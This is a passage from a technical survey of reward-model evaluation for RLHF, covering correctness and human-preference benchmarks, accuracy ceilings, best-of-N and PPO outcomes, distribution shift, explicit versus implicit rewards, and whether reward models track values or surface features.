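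A correctness label is evidence about preferences only if people would prefer the correct response once they knew which one was correct. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume this of experts in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic and drug interactions. It also lets correctness benchmarks detect when a reward model has learned the wrong target, which new labels from the workers who labeled its training data would miss. If those workers consistently believe confident falsehoods, a reward model that has learned to favor such falsehoods will lose points on Factuality.

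Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that contains both kinds of label. The human-preference part has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see responses from two unnamed language models and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 strong models. The correctness part takes 2,555 prompts from existing tests of knowledge, science, math, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each from the same language model. A program determines which responses are correct. Always choosing the longer response gives only 46% accuracy on this part, so a reward model can't do well on it just by preferring longer responses.

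The two kinds of label can rank models in opposite orders. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model with 70 billion weights, scores 76.5 on RewardBench 2 and 64.2 on PPE's human votes. GPT-4o, working as a judge, scores lower on RewardBench 2 (64.9) but higher on the votes (67.7). A Skywork model with 0.6 billion weights also beats INF-ORM on the votes, with 65.3, but trails it by 15 points on RewardBench 2.

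Malik and colleagues report a much closer relationship. Across 17 reward models that they trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlate at 0.95 with the correctness part of PPE and at 0.89 with its human votes. But they deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed labels, and a few very bad models can make any two tests of quality look closely related. Without those three, the paper's published scores give correlations of about 0.81 with correctness and only 0.46 with human votes. Some of that drop occurs because the remaining 14 models perform so similarly, all getting between 59.5% and 63.5% of the votes right. Among reasonably good reward models, then, RewardBench 2 scores predict results on other tests of correctness fairly well but predict what people choose only weakly.

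RMB has 25,845 items covering 49 practical uses, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). A language model judged which responses were better, so a high score shows agreement with that model. RM-Bench labels responses by correctness and varies their style. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, and the wrong response does in Hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters, which gets 88.9% on Easy and 42.1% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. The same model scores 94.3 on the first RewardBench. Other benchmarks reword existing items or test for the preferences of particular people.

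### Equally good answers

The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. The domain score combines two tests. The first is whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

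Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. It passes the first test because both right answers score higher than the wrong one. It fails the second because red and green are 0.8 apart, while green and brown are 0.3 apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that 69% of people would choose red over green, but only 57% would choose green over brown.

In the ideal solution of RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.8 multiplies the odds of "red" against "green" by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. An assistant that named both colors equally often before training would almost always say "red" afterward. Best-of-N would have a similar effect whenever both colors appeared among the candidates. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this, because both answers are correct.

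Ties comes closest of any part of RewardBench 2 to testing the structure of preferences, since it scores the size of the gaps as well as their order. But the designers inferred the indifference from the question instead of observing it in people. If 69% of workers click on "red", perhaps because they like the color, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give "red" the extra 0.8 points and may lose marks for it. PPE's accuracy figure doesn't test indifference either, because Frick and colleagues leave out comparisons in which the user voted for a tie.

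### The highest score that makes sense

A perfect reward model could score close to 100% on correctness labels, falling short only where the labels are wrong. The limit is lower for labels based on human choices because people disagree. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the workers who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and workers in a separate group did so about 77% of the time.

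People sometimes treat the agreement rate as the ceiling for a reward model, but the real ceiling can be higher. Suppose a share $p$ of workers prefers the first of two responses. Two workers picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

while a reward model that always sides with the majority matches a random worker with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If workers split 84 to 16 on every pair, they agree with each other 73% of the time, and the best possible reward model matches 84% of their choices. It has an advantage over any single worker because it never takes the minority side.

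The same 73% agreement rate could also arise if workers were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. No reward model could then match more than 73% of their choices, because the evenly split pairs have no majority to predict. These two cases are the extremes, so an agreement rate of 73% puts the ceiling somewhere between 73% and 84%. Researchers would need several labels for each pair to find out where.

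PPE has only one vote per comparison, so the highest accuracy a model could reach on it is unknown. Liu and colleagues report that an 8-billion-weight Skywork model built on Qwen3 matches 70.6% of the votes. That could be well below the maximum or quite near it, particularly since Frick and colleagues picked strong language models whose responses are often hard to tell apart. A reward model that gets 30% of human choices wrong may therefore have missed no pattern in people's preferences. Claiming otherwise would first require showing that a second group of people, or the same people on another day, would predict the choices better than the reward model does.

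If developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice, the accuracy ceiling rises. The labelers still disagree, but the test no longer includes their disagreement.

### Does a better score lead to a better assistant?

A benchmark is useful to developers if it predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. Malik and colleagues first tested whether RewardBench 2 does this for best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

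That is a strong result, but the two tasks are very similar, since both involve picking the best of several responses. Most of the seven tests also have answers that a program can check, so the correlation is mainly between two measures of correctness. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses because stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice between them made little difference.

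Training a language model on the scores gave quite different results. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models in turn. They then averaged its results on nine tests. The average before training was 54.1. The table shows six of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
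|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, had at least some Tulu data and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. All nine led to results between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best result came from a reward model near the bottom of the benchmark range. A language model trained by DPO on the same preference data got 60.3. A gain of almost 20 points on the benchmark therefore made no visible difference to the results. A mediocre reward model may be good enough for these nine tests, or something else may limit the results, such as what an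 8-billion-weight model can learn from these prompts. The benchmark was useful for identifying reward models bad enough to do harm, but not for ranking the decent ones.

The last row is more surprising, because the reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 barely changed the language model's performance. The other two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did only slightly better, with 55.8 and 56.4 after PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a network descends. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are closely related, since different teams trained them from the same Llama base model, but their later training differs. A mismatch in prompts also hurt performance. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5. The gap for the Llama-based models remained when the researchers repeated the runs with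 a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model.

The reward model's grasp of preferences is hard to blame for this, given the best-of-16 results. The responses in that test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same language model that PPO later trained, and the Llama-based reward model in the last row picked better ones than any of the other 16 reward models did. Yet training with it failed to improve the language model's writing. The problem arose during training, and accuracy on a fixed set of responses didn't reveal it.

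Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family. This is a reason for benchmarks to include responses from many different models, as RewardBench 2 does, though it is unclear whether the bias is related to the poor PPO results. They advise applying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model rather than downloading the high scorer itself.

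To measure what people want more closely, Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users voted on their responses. Among the top reward models, the higher the score on the first RewardBench, the worse the language models trained with them tended to do in the votes. The finding covers only an older benchmark and a small selection of reward models, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to tests with checkable answers.

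### Accuracy and the training signal

Malik and colleagues cite another reason accuracy can mislead. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that it also matters how much the scores vary across the responses that the language model in training actually writes.

The reason is visible in the formula for a training step. Leaving out the KL penalty, the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the weights for a prompt $x$ is

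$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the model's own responses to that prompt. Each response becomes more likely if it scores above the average and less likely if it scores below. If all the responses score almost the same, every term is close to zero, and the model hardly changes.

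A reward model that gives four responses of increasing quality scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 ranks them perfectly. Another that scores them 1, 3, 2 and 4 gets one of the six comparisons wrong. The second model is less accurate, but its scores differ about a hundred times as much, so it will push the language model towards the best response much faster. If training includes a KL penalty, the differences in the first model's scores may be too small to outweigh the penalty for changing the language model at all.

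Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose large gaps are between the wrong kinds of answers. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish 5 points below ordinary prose, but a careless answer only 0.01 below a careful one. If the language model never writes gibberish, the 5-point gap doesn't affect training. Scaling up the scores enough for the 0.01 gap to matter would also scale up any errors the reward model makes among ordinary answers.

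The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, because two language models write different responses to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore be a good training signal for one and a poor signal for the other. This might explain part of the lineage effect, but the PPO experiments don't test it. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The reward model that separates four responses by hundredths of a point would always pick the best one.

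## Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, responses and preference datasets

A benchmark score measures a reward model's accuracy on one collection of prompts, responses and labels. All three can change when developers use the model. Users may ask about new topics, a newer language model may write the responses, and users may have different preferences from the people who labeled the original data. Researchers call data that differs in these ways out-of-distribution and measure how far accuracy falls on it.

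### Three kinds of shift

A test on new prompts changes only the subject. For example, a researcher might train a reward model on cooking questions and test it on tax questions, with the same language model writing the answers and the same workers judging them. A test on new responses keeps the same prompts but uses a different language model to answer them, perhaps at greater length or with subtler mistakes. The judges' preferences stay the same in both tests, so if accuracy drops, either the reward model is making new errors or the new pairs are harder to judge.

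New judges or new labelling rules change the preferences a reward model has to predict. Suppose one company tells its workers to reward thorough answers, another tells its workers to reward brief ones, and the two groups agree on 70% of pairs. A reward model that predicted the first group's choices perfectly would score 70% on the second group's labels. The other 30% would be wrong because the groups disagree, and a better network couldn't correct those errors without information about the second group.

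Public preference datasets usually differ in all three ways, so most studies of transfer measure the combined effect of these shifts. A few researchers have measured each shift separately.

### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across the three languages.

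| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the reward model is and how often it is right. If it is 90% confident in its choices in a group of comparisons but gets only 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The model was less accurate and more overconfident on translated summaries.

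Unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy much more than unfamiliar prompts do, probably because both responses in a pair share the prompt. A change to the prompt affects both vectors, and much of its effect may cancel when the model compares the scores. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted words at random, and even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected. A reward model that can still choose between two summaries without a readable original must be relying on something in the summaries themselves, such as how well they read, rather than checking them against the original.

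The translated summaries are also a weak test of how well a network has learned preferences. A network that handles French poorly will miss differences between French summaries, however well it has learned what people want from a summary. And machine translation may blur the differences that led people to choose one summary over another.

It would help to know when a prompt or response is unfamiliar to a reward model. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect this from the overall level of its scores for the two responses, using $-\log(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)})$. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the method scored 73 at detecting translated summaries and 63 at detecting translated prompts. It is perhaps surprising that it worked at all, because training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

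### The same meaning in other words

A gentler test keeps the content of both responses and changes only how they look. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to items from the first RewardBench. Some were ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of a faulty one. The better response should still score higher after each change, but all ten leading reward models it tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below 50%.

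RewardBench's math items are flawed because the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on format would have fallen to nearly zero, so this one relied mostly on the mathematics. But format must have decided the result for at least 22% of the items.

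Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model of their own on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations, and tested a remedy. They had a language model paraphrase each response $y$ as $\tilde y$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the rating in the training data, and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares the resulting model with one trained in the ordinary way.

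| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: original items | Ordinary training: changed items | With penalty: original items | With penalty: changed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The ordinary model is less fragile in normal use than the average drop suggests. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 7 points in three of the categories and 12 in Safety, and the stranger changes account for most of the rest of the drop. Still, a model that has learned to prefer certain content shouldn't lose even 5 points when that content is reworded.

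The penalty adds no human choices. It uses the ratings the model already had and only trains the model to give two wordings the same score, yet it roughly halves the drop in the two Chat categories. It also reduces the drop for changes that don't resemble paraphrases. So the ordinary model probably didn't lack information about what people prefer. It more likely weighted that information wrongly, since its scores depended on surface features it could have ignored. The penalized model was also more useful. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, or picked responses for further training, a language-model judge preferred the penalized model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

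### From Python to American history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested much larger differences between training and test data. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets and measured how accurately reward models identified which of two responses followed an instruction better. Most of their results come from LLaMA-30B, an open language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the exact accuracies are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it compares each result with the same network's accuracy after training on the test topic.

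Training often carried over well to unfamiliar tasks. After training on Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time, which was 87% of the accuracy of the best version trained on history. Training on easy visual puzzles also led to 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

These results seem to suggest that the model had learned a general idea of following instructions. To test this, Clymer and colleagues wrote items in which any rule other than following the instruction would lead to the wrong choice. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer to such prompts. They also favored accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

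The researchers found a pattern in these mistakes when they compared the trained reward model with a simple rule that involves no preference training. The rule picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test items, but with the correct label on only 66%. It also tended to be more accurate on the test sets where the rule was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.7.

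Correct answers to history questions tend to be more probable than wrong ones, so a reward model could do well on these questions without having learned to judge whether a response follows an instruction. This weakens the evidence from transfer to history questions. High transfer shows that something the model learned also works on the new data, but that could be the preference itself or a feature that goes with the preferred response in both the training data and the new data.

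It is less clear why reward models would favor probable text. The design doesn't build in this bias, since the score head starts from random weights and reversing all the training labels would reverse what the model prefers. The model could have learned the bias from the training pairs, where the better response is usually the more probable one. If so, the bias should be strongest after training on pairs where probability best predicts which response is better, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.2. They suggest that training may instead teach the model to favor features that are common in the original text, such as an agreeable manner, but say that their evidence for this is also weak.

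One benchmark collects 15 difficult shifts between training and test data, including large changes of topic and items designed to expose when a model has learned the wrong rule. The best of seven methods, Mass Mean Shift, was close to guessing, or worse, on six of them. It leaves the network unchanged, subtracts the average vector of the worse responses from that of the better ones, and scores new responses by how closely their vectors align with the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate when the training and test data matched (94% versus 86%), but it transferred less well.

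When the network failed, it probably still represented the distinctions it needed. After training on at most 650 examples from the test topic or a cleaned-up version of it, the same network could usually make nearly all the correct choices. Clymer and colleagues caution that such training might teach the network something new instead of drawing on what it already represents. Training on more examples of ordinary instructions wouldn't have helped much, because the obedient answer to an ordinary instruction is nearly always the sensible and probable one too. This also suggests that the network weighted those distinctions wrongly. Testing whether reward models follow values or features that merely accompany them requires experiments that deliberately separate the two.

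One of the test sets also uses different judges. Its labels show which of two comments on a debating forum received more upvotes, and the student who checked samples of the data agreed with only 61% of them. A low score on this set may just mean that the reward model's rankings, like the student's, differ from those of the forum's users.

### One network, two kinds of score

Transfer also depends on how researchers get a score from the network. They can train the same starting network on the same preference pairs either as an explicit reward model, which has a score head, or with DPO, which produces an implicit reward.

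Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models and three preference datasets. They tested each reward model on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their published results across the nine combinations of language model and dataset gives almost identical accuracy on familiar data, 76.6% for the explicit models and 76.7% for the implicit ones. On the other datasets, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%, and the largest gap was 7 points.

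Both kinds lost at least 10 points when the dataset changed, far more than the difference between them. People labelled some of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled others, so part of the drop may come from the change of judge. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two tests that kept the judges the same. In one, the same labellers judged summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts. In the other, Llama 3 wrote new responses to familiar prompts, and GPT-4 labelled them by the same procedure as before. The implicit reward did worse in both tests, so its disadvantage doesn't depend on a change of judge.

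A follow-up, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), explains why. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on statements paired with four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, always labelling agreement as better. Both kinds learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still got every comparison right, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, scoring disagreement above agreement in almost every case.

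The reason is easiest to see if training changes only the last layer and leaves the representation alone. After one training step on a pair, the explicit score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x, \bar y) \cdot \big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the worker did not make. Suppose "Yes" beats "No" in training, and their vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If "Sure" has the vector $(0.9, 0.2)$, the product is 1.8, so its score rises even though the word never appears in the training data. The representation already treats it as similar to "Yes".

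The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, which must add up to one. Making "Yes" more probable can therefore make "Sure" less probable. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and a fixed representation, the implicit reward does no better than chance at choosing between two words missing from the training data.

On real conversations the difference is smaller, and explicit models aren't always more accurate. After training on UltraFeedback, a large dataset labelled by GPT-4, explicit models got 66.5% right on paraphrased or translated responses and implicit ones 60.2%. On math and programming, implicit models did better, with 72.0% against 62.1%. But on reasoning questions, Lin and colleagues found that the explicit version of a small Gemma model trained on the same dataset scored 83.0% and the implicit version 71.7%. It is therefore unclear which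 kind is more accurate on a completely new subject.

In the experiment with reworded responses, the implicit models scored 2%, but a score head on the same starting network scored 100%. The network therefore represented the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, although someone who had tested only the implicit models could have concluded that it didn't.

### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

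Developers expect that as AI systems improve, people may no longer be able to judge the responses reliably. Researchers imitate this problem by having a weak model label the training pairs for a stronger one. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the most detailed recent study of transfer between datasets, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on half of a dataset with its original labels. The small model then labelled the other half, giving each pair a probability instead of a simple choice, and a larger model learned from those labels. They mainly wanted to know whether the larger model, the student, would also do well on datasets it had never seen.

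The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with students from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows results for a Llama student with 8 billion weights and a teacher with 1 billion. Every model except those in the last row learned from the prompts and responses in HelpSteer3.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
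| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, teacher's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Student, labels from SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model, trained on the dataset in each column | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student did slightly better than its teacher on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only a few points above guessing. The researchers suspected that training had pushed the student's representation toward features peculiar to HelpSteer3. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving away from the original network:

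$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the student's vectors and those of a frozen copy, taken at the last layer over all the tokens of both responses. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the student gained almost 7 points on Anthropic Helpful and 3 on UltraFeedback, and also improved on HelpSteer3.

ANCHOR's benefit is smaller across all the datasets. Le and colleagues measured how far each student fell short of a strong model trained on the test dataset itself. The average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets was 6.4 points without ANCHOR and 5.5 with it. They also tested strong models trained on the first dataset's original labels rather than a weak teacher's. These models still fell short by 5.2 points on average, so most of the shortfall comes from changing the dataset. ANCHOR mainly reduces the small part that comes from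 the weak teacher.

This 5.2-point average includes some odd results. Strong models trained on RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets, did better on another, PKU-SafeRLHF, than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Llama's accuracy was 96.5% when trained on RAIL and 89.3% when trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The accuracy of a model trained on the test dataset is therefore not an upper limit. Some of this transfer may occur because the shorter response is usually preferred in both datasets. But always choosing the shorter response would be only about 62% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the models must have learned more than that.

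### Lost distinctions or different judges

Le and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a failure of representation. In terms of the five explanations, this would mean that training on HelpSteer3 erased distinctions that the judges in other datasets care about.

The first of their two kinds of evidence is that students trained with ANCHOR stay closer to the original network and transfer better. But the students that stayed closest, with $\lambda = 0.01$, did worse than those with the much weaker penalty, so closeness alone doesn't explain the better transfer. A similar penalty on the network's weights instead of its vectors did better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but worse on the other two datasets.

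The second is a probe, a new linear classifier that the researchers trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels with each student's network frozen, then tested on the other datasets. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored 55.1% with the ordinary student's vectors and 60.0% with ANCHOR's. This shows that a rule learned from HelpSteer3 transfers better from the anchored representation. It doesn't show that the ordinary student had lost anything, because the probe never saw an Anthropic label. If a probe trained on Anthropic Helpful labels reached about 72%, the ordinary student's network would still contain the relevant distinctions, whereas a score near 55% would be much better evidence that they were gone.

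The results for SEAM, a comparison method, suggest another explanation. SEAM labels the pairs differently. The strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. For Llama, switching to these labels cut accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 17 points and raised it on Anthropic Helpful by 8. For Qwen, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on HelpSteer3 and rose by 8.2 on Anthropic Helpful, from 59.4% to 67.6%. The student learned from the same HelpSteer3 prompts and responses in both cases, and neither set of labels came from Anthropic's workers.

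The two accuracies moved in opposite directions, which is what one would expect if HelpSteer3's raters favored some things that Anthropic's workers didn't. Both should have fallen if the student had simply become worse at judging responses. HelpSteer3 also combines graded ratings from several people, while Anthropic's workers simply chose between two responses. ANCHOR also failed on this transfer for Qwen, scoring 56.8%, lower than the weak teacher's 59.4%, and neither a stronger penalty nor a different layer solved the problem.

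The datasets also differ in the length of their prompts and responses. The average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long. A student could do badly on Anthropic Helpful because it had seen few short answers, in which case training it on more pairs with short answers would fix the problem. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses and labelling rules change together in their tests, and that they haven't shown drift to be the only cause.

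Having HelpSteer3's annotators label a sample of the Anthropic pairs would be the cleanest way to separate these causes. The strong Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels agrees with Anthropic's workers 61% of the time. If the annotators also agreed with the workers about 61% of the time, and the model matched the annotators' choices well, the model would have transferred successfully, and its low score would reflect disagreement between the two groups. If the annotators agreed with the workers much more often than the model does, the model would be making mistakes about the preferences it was trained on.

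## Whether reward models track values or features that accompany them

A reward model may predict people's choices well on unfamiliar data without having learned the value behind those choices. Suppose a company trains a reward model on replies to upset customers, and its workers always choose the kinder reply. If the kinder reply is also the more formal one in every pair, a model that scores formality will predict the choices as well as one that scores kindness, and the company can't tell from the labels which feature the workers cared about.

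### When two features always go together

Let the representation contain one number for kindness and one for formality, each equal to 1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the rejected one. The gap between the two scores is then

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = w_{\text{kind}} + w_{\text{formal}}.$$

Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a gap of 2, so they have the same training loss. Their gaps differ only for a pair that never occurs in the data, such as a kind but casual reply against a cold but formal one. For that pair, the gap is $w_{\text{kind}} - w_{\text{formal}}$, which is 2, 0 and −2 respectively.

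The underlying language model influences which weights training produces. Suppose its vectors for the two replies differ by 1 along the kindness direction and by 3 along the formality direction, perhaps because formality affects more of the words. If developers train only the score head, starting from zero, each weight grows in proportion to the difference along its direction, so the weights end up in the ratio 1 to 3. On the new pair, the kind reply gains 1 × 1 for its kindness and loses 3 × 3 for its casual tone. The cold reply therefore scores much higher, even though the network represents kindness well.

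In real data, kindness and formality rarely coincide perfectly. If the kinder response is the less formal one in 5% of 77,000 pairs, a network that scores only formality gets those 3,850 pairs wrong, and training can correct it. The risk that the network learns formality instead of kindness is greatest when such exceptions are very rare, or when formality also influences the workers' choices.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents the goal as a causal diagram. One group of factors should determine the reward, while another, such as length and style, only accompanies the first. A robust reward model's score shouldn't change when only the second group changes. But someone has to decide which features belong in which group, and they can't use the preference data to do this for two features that always occur together.

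### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) paired values with superficial features in a set of examples, then separated them in a test question to see which of the two a language model followed.

The researchers used eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and not harming others, and five are social values from Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as tradition and security. For the superficial features, GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. Crowdworkers rated how shallow, neutral and widely applicable each pair was, and the researchers kept the best 20.

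In one example, a user is choosing between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The first tool adapts to its user and tries to avoid harming the people involved. The second sticks to fixed methods and corrects its past mistakes. The language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices like this, in which the user always takes the adaptive tool that avoids harm. The test question then swaps the features, so that the fixed tool avoids harm and the adaptive one corrects mistakes. The model's prediction of which tool the user would choose shows whether it has followed the value (avoiding harm) or the superficial feature (adapting to the user).

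The researchers repeated this for 400 combinations of values, features and settings, and collected about 105,000 usable answers from nine language models. The models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows each model's rate and the results of two follow-up experiments with different prompts.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the deeper value | Told to reason first |
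|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the larger model did better in two of the five comparisons within a model family. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Having them reason first lowered it to 25%, apparently because their written reasoning often focused on the superficial features. The rate also varied by value. It was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism, but well below the average for fidelity and self-improvement.

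Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Every example fits both rules equally well, so this result is expected if the models' existing tendencies determined which rule they followed.

### What the 30% rate means

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials in three studies with people. In the first, excluding undecided ratings, participants correctly classified 90% of the values and a selection of the features as deep or shallow. In the second, they learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, they learned which value and feature each option was meant to have and matched the descriptions correctly in 98% of 210 trials.

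So the descriptions express the values, and people find it reasonable for values to guide such choices. But none of the three studies gave people the test itself. Someone who saw a stranger choose the adaptive tool 40 times might well conclude that the stranger likes adaptive tools. The researchers concede that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, since values are subtler than surface features and don't always guide choices. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how far 30% falls below a reasonable score.

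The experiment also differs from reward modeling. The language models learned from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and then predicted one user's choice. A reward model learns by updating its weights on tens of thousands of pairs, and in most datasets some of those pairs separate the features. The researchers suggest reading the result as a measure of the tendencies that language models already have when they encounter new preference data. Those tendencies matter for reward models, which start from the same kind of network, but the 30% figure doesn't apply to them. The nine models are also at least a generation older than current ones.

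The benchmark doesn't cover the models' internal vectors, so it can't directly show whether the models have lost a distinction or weight it wrongly. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the language models the same tasks they had given people and stated which values were involved. The models were highly accurate, so they could recognize which tool avoids harm. This is evidence that they hadn't lost the distinction. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to infer which value lies behind a series of choices unless someone names it.

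That is closer to wrong weighting, but the follow-up also made the task easier by leaving out examples that pointed to a superficial feature. A more informative test would keep those misleading examples and name the value. If the models then chose by the value, their difficulty would have been inferring it, but if they still chose by the superficial feature, they would be giving it too much weight.

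### Values inherited from the language model

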